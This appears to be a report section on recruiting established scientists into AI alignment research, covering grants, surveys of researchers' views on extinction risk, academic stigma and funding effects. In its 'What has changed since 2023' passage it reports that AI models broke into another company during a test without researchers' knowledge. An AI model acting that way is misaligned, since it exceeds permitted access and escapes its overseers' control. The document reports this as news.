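The Alignment Project has attracted established scientists from outside AI safety. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists known for their work on information and incentives. They are studying how to set rules for AI systems, including what a designer should make an agent remember or forget, a question economists cannot ask about people. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports a grant to two more economists, Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, for work on trust between people and AI.

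Most of the projects that funders have described apply a scientist's existing methods to a new subject, which Gautheron calls conversion. The physicist Eva Silverstein is working with Surya Ganguli, who has studied neural networks for many years, to test a way of training models that she had already helped to develop. Yonatan Kahn, at Toronto, will use simulated particle physics data to test how AI systems learn, because physicists know exactly how the data was generated.

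Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is working on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. A model that fails once in ten million answers has about a 90% chance of passing a million tests. Statisticians have standard tools for estimating such small risks, and Jiang will apply them to language models. She can do this without leaving statistics, and the result could be useful to alignment even if she never does another project like it.

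Many other recipients already worked on AI. Three of the four Canadian award-holders, including Jiang, were already Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists Ben Van Roy, John Duchi and Ramesh Johari, and Van Roy and Duchi had worked on machine learning for years. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who also advises the Alignment Project. AISI says it takes conflicts of interest into account.

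These examples come from the funders and universities, which choose projects that sound interesting, and they cover only about a sixth of the 60. They don't show what the researchers would have done without the money. Economists and statisticians everywhere have become more interested in AI, so some of these researchers would probably have started similar projects anyway, and others may have relabelled work they were already planning.

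UK AISI's *Grants* states that its smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000, is for research that would not happen otherwise, but any applicant can claim to meet this condition. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that it had seen many researchers switch into safety research over the previous few years, but it did not say how many or whether grants had caused them to switch.

There seems to be no independent evaluation of any of these schemes yet, and it is too early to measure lasting change. AISI has unusually good data for an evaluation, because it knows who won, who was shortlisted but rejected, and who else applied. Researchers could compare each group's publications before and after the awards, as Myers and the Swedish team did. A study in about 2029 would show whether the winners kept working on alignment after their grants ended. It would be more useful if AISI also recorded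 now which of the 60 had never worked on alignment before.

Resolution doubts that money is the main shortage. It says funders have trouble spending what they already have partly because few experienced researchers could help found new groups, and that its own hiring may make this worse. It does not currently plan to recruit people who still need much mentoring. If several well-funded organisations hire in the same way, they will mostly compete for people who already work on alignment, and the extra money will raise those people's pay faster than it adds to their number.

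## Whether work on AI existential risk costs an academic standing

Established scientists may also stay out of alignment because they worry about what their colleagues would think. In the decision rule this is S, lost standing, which the invented number theorist valued at $150,000. That figure covers several concerns. Her colleagues might ridicule her for taking talk of human extinction seriously. She might write papers that no respected journal is equipped to judge, and her doctoral students might find it harder to get academic jobs. People might assume she had joined a movement or was speaking for a funder. If she publicly called for AI development to slow down, she would also be taking a political side.

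Tenure protects a professor from some of this, since colleagues who laugh at her can't fire her, but it doesn't protect her students. How hard it is for her to publish in journals depends on what she writes. Referees in theoretical computer science can check a proof about when a training method produces honest answers, but they have no agreed way to check an argument that AI will probably cause extinction within 20 years.

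### How AI researchers see the risk

Surveys can show whether AI researchers find existential risk absurd, though they don't measure lost standing directly. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) presents the latest, from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited replied. They gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more.

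| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of an outcome like extinction | Want more AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 47% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | Similar to 2023 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

The 2016 and 2022 medians come from a slightly different question, about "extremely bad" outcomes with extinction as an example. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that another team found a median of only 2%. Support for safety research seems to have grown mostly before 2022. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted to give it more priority, up from 47%, but cautions that different definitions of safety research may explain part of the rise.

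People who already worry about AI may be more likely to answer the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitations don't mention risk, and that only about 10% of respondents in 2023 had particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. This is a good response to the concern about bias, but it also means many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the question.

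AI researchers express much less concern about extinction when asked to name the one thing about AI that worries them most. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put this question to 4,260 of them in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Deliberate misuse was the most common answer, at 11%, and 7% named the effect on jobs. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also had widely scattered concerns, and no risk appeared in more than 27% of their top-three lists for the next five years.

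These results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fake news. But a person who firmly believed that estimate would probably worry about extinction most, so many researchers seem unsure of their estimates. A newcomer to AI existential risk can expect most AI researchers to agree that safety deserves more work, but few to share her focus on extinction.

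All these surveys covered people who work on AI. A number theorist's standing depends mainly on other mathematicians, and nobody seems to have surveyed them about this.

### Papers, jobs and Yoshua Bengio's account

There seems to be no study of whether journals and conferences reject work on existential risk more often than comparable work, or whether students who write about it get fewer academic posts. Researchers could test the first by sending reviewers the same technical paper with an introduction about either reliable software or human extinction. The closest evidence on careers is the penalty doctoral applicants face for changing discipline, which would affect a mathematician's students who moved to any new discipline, not only those who moved to alignment.

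First-hand accounts are weaker evidence, since the people who give them chose to speak and usually had secure positions. The most detailed is by Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher who had worked on AI since 1986 and changed his mind about its dangers in 2023. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says that he read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before it came out. He understood Russell's argument that people might lose control of advanced AI, but thought the danger was far off and kept to his own research. He was glad that other people studied AI safety, so at least in his case, staying out of the subject was not a sign of contempt for it.

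ChatGPT changed his mind. He first looked for its failures, but grew more impressed over a month or two. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. He started reading more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio writes mostly about how thinking about AI risk affected his view of himself. He had built his career on the idea that his work was good for humanity, and it was painful to think that it might be destructive. He says that people tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments. If he is right, AI researchers have a reason to avoid the subject that is separate from their colleagues' opinions. A number theorist would not have this reason, because she has not helped to build AI.

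Bengio also objects to people who ridicule others' views as science fiction, though he doesn't describe colleagues ridiculing him. He does describe being embarrassed by the press, when a BBC headline said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never said this. As one of the most honoured researchers in his field, he could withstand the embarrassment, but a less famous scientist might find it harder to correct the record.

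### How a stigma can outlast private doubt

Suppose that seven of the ten professors in a department privately think extinction risk deserves serious research. Each believes that only two or three of the others agree, and will speak up only if at least half the department seems to be on their side, so all seven stay quiet. The other three find the subject silly and joke about it freely, and everyone takes the others' silence as agreement with the jokes. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It can preserve a stigma that most people don't support, but it can also end quickly. If three of the seven signed a public letter, the other four would discover that they had allies.

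The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023, was a single sentence saying that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Its introduction said the aim was to overcome the difficulty of voicing such concerns. Many leading AI researchers signed, so no signer had to voice them alone. The organizers evidently believed that people were holding back, but their belief doesn't prove it.

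Testing for pluralistic ignorance requires asking people both what they think and what they expect others to think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) did this with 327 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence, and its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for their field. Respondents predicted a roughly even split, so they knew that the subject was controversial and did not greatly overestimate the opposition.

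They made much larger mistakes on other subjects. They expected 53% to agree that the field should learn more from neighbouring disciplines, and 82% did. They expected 47% to agree that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They could badly misjudge opinion in their field, but apparently did not do so about AGI.

This is the best evidence available, and it counts against the idea that mistaken beliefs about colleagues were sustaining a stigma in 2022. But only about 5% of the researchers who qualified responded, and many of them had heard of the survey on Twitter. Michael and colleagues also asked whether people agreed with a statement, not whether they would think less of a colleague who worked on the subject. The answers could differ, because a department can agree that a subject is important and still refuse to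 hire anyone who studies it.

A survey result from 2023 suggests that some disapproval remained. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), about 55% of respondents attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of the general public, but they might also see a mathematician new to AI as someone who misunderstands it.

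### The sceptics' case

Many critics would say that work on AI existential risk has low standing because its arguments are weak. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of this kind, so any probability is a guess, and the guesses vary widely. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for such numbers, because doing so assumes they have special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. O'Donovan's team thinks researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", whose harms come from the way people use it. Scientists might reasonably want better evidence before they admire a colleague's work on extinction.

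Critics also think the subject distracts from present harms. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones that fall unequally on different people. A professor has limited time and students, so if she works on extinction risk, she has less of both for studying, say, biased hiring software. Colleagues who think less of her for this are making a judgement about priorities. Scientists make such judgements about every subject, and Polanyi thought science depended on them.

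Researchers also disagree about whether current methods can lead to AI that is dangerous in this way. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the doubt hasn't disappeared. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews, 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 22% thought it already existed.

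Prejudice and reasoned doubt can look alike from outside. But people with reasons for their doubt should change their minds when the evidence changes, as Bengio did, and should accept a sound technical result whatever worry led to it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The sceptics may not have heard the arguments, but people who worry about AI are also more likely to read about safety in the first place, so their concern may explain their familiarity.

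### What has changed since 2023

Concern about AI risk did not become steadily more respectable after the warnings of 2023. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, says that for most of the following two years the people who predicted disaster seemed to be losing the argument. Then in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the researchers' knowledge.

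In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". Coxon also claimed that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Commercial caution would explain their public restraint better than pluralistic ignorance would.

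These statements make it much harder to dismiss the subject as the concern of people who know nothing about AI. But most come from people who already worked on AI, often on its safety. The campaign group Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented.

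The Cybernews poll is the main evidence of other researchers' views since the summer. About 30% of respondents thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. The sample is too small to support much, and nothing comparable exists for mathematicians or physicists. A professor who raises the subject in late 2026 will probably seem less eccentric than she would have in 2022, but her department may still not count papers on it towards promotion.

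Greater attention also brings more political exposure. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. A professor who argues publicly for a slowdown is therefore likely to have some colleagues who strongly disagree, though she can avoid most of this by keeping to technical work.

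That is one reason to think alignment carries less stigma than existential risk. A statistician who estimates how often a language model fails needs no opinion on extinction, and her colleagues can judge the statistics. The 2023 survey also gives some indirect evidence. One version of its question on safety research included work on long-term existential risks among its examples, along with formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) and policy research. Support for safety research was about the same in both versions, so mentioning existential risk did not deter most respondents, though they may have been thinking of the other examples.

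The gap in standing between work on alignment and work on existential risk may also be smaller than it looks. Some researchers study alignment because they fear extinction, and colleagues who know this may judge them by that motive. No survey has measured the standing of the two subjects separately.

### How the money and its source affect standing

The reported objections to Jacob Tsimerman's move were mostly about AI companies and what AI is doing to mathematics, which suggests the employer can matter more than the subject. Many academics in AI also distrust companies. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on their field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. A professor who takes company money may therefore have to defend the funding as well as the research.

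Funders with a known view of AI risk have a similar problem. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey mainly for its questions, but also point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Grace replies that she could easily raise money for such work and so has little reason to please any particular funder. She also reports that invitations with different logos and affiliations had similar response rates, which suggests that the organisation's name deterred few people.

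The two teams also disagree about the response rate to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6%, which counts everybody who started the questionnaire, while Grace puts it at 4%, which is close to the share whose answers the team analysed. Readers can check this from the published numbers, but they can't check a scientist's sincerity, so the identity of her funder probably damages trust in her general warnings about AI more than trust in her proofs. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepted this in her interview with Palisade, inviting viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her.

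A large payment can also lower a scientist's standing by making her look as if she changed her opinions for money. In the foundation's original offer, the number theorist was $100,000 short of accepting. Suppose that each extra dollar of pay costs her k dollars of standing. To close a gap of G, the foundation then has to add

G / (1 − k)

because only 1 − k of each dollar is a net gain to her.

| Standing lost per extra dollar (k) | Extra pay needed to close a $100,000 gap |
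|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 |
| $0.20 | $125,000 |
| $0.50 | $200,000 |
| $1 or more | No amount is enough |

The invented figures show why very large offers might fail with scientists who care a lot about their reputations. A supplement kept private would avoid the harm to reputation, but it would look worse than a public one if a newspaper found out. A company salary can also do less harm than a foundation's supplement, since people expect companies to pay well.

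Prestige can reduce the loss of standing. If a national academy chose the number theorist for a fellowship that the foundation paid for, her colleagues could read the award as a judgement of her ability. Suppose this halved her loss of standing to $75,000. The foundation would then need to offer her only $25,000 more, saving $75,000. This would work only if the academy chose independently, and it might then choose somebody else.

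Giving a professor money or honours does not protect her students' careers. A funder could pay for several years of postdoctoral work for each student, ideally with a supervisor in an established field, so that one sceptical hiring committee would not end that student's career. Tenured professors may care more about their students' prospects than about their own reputations, since they have less to lose than their students do.

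Colleagues can make it harder for a scientist to accept money, as they did with the pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative, but they can also make it easier. The first professor in a department to take up alignment is joked about much more than the fifth. A funder might therefore offer the first one more money than the others, or invite two colleagues together so that neither is the only one.
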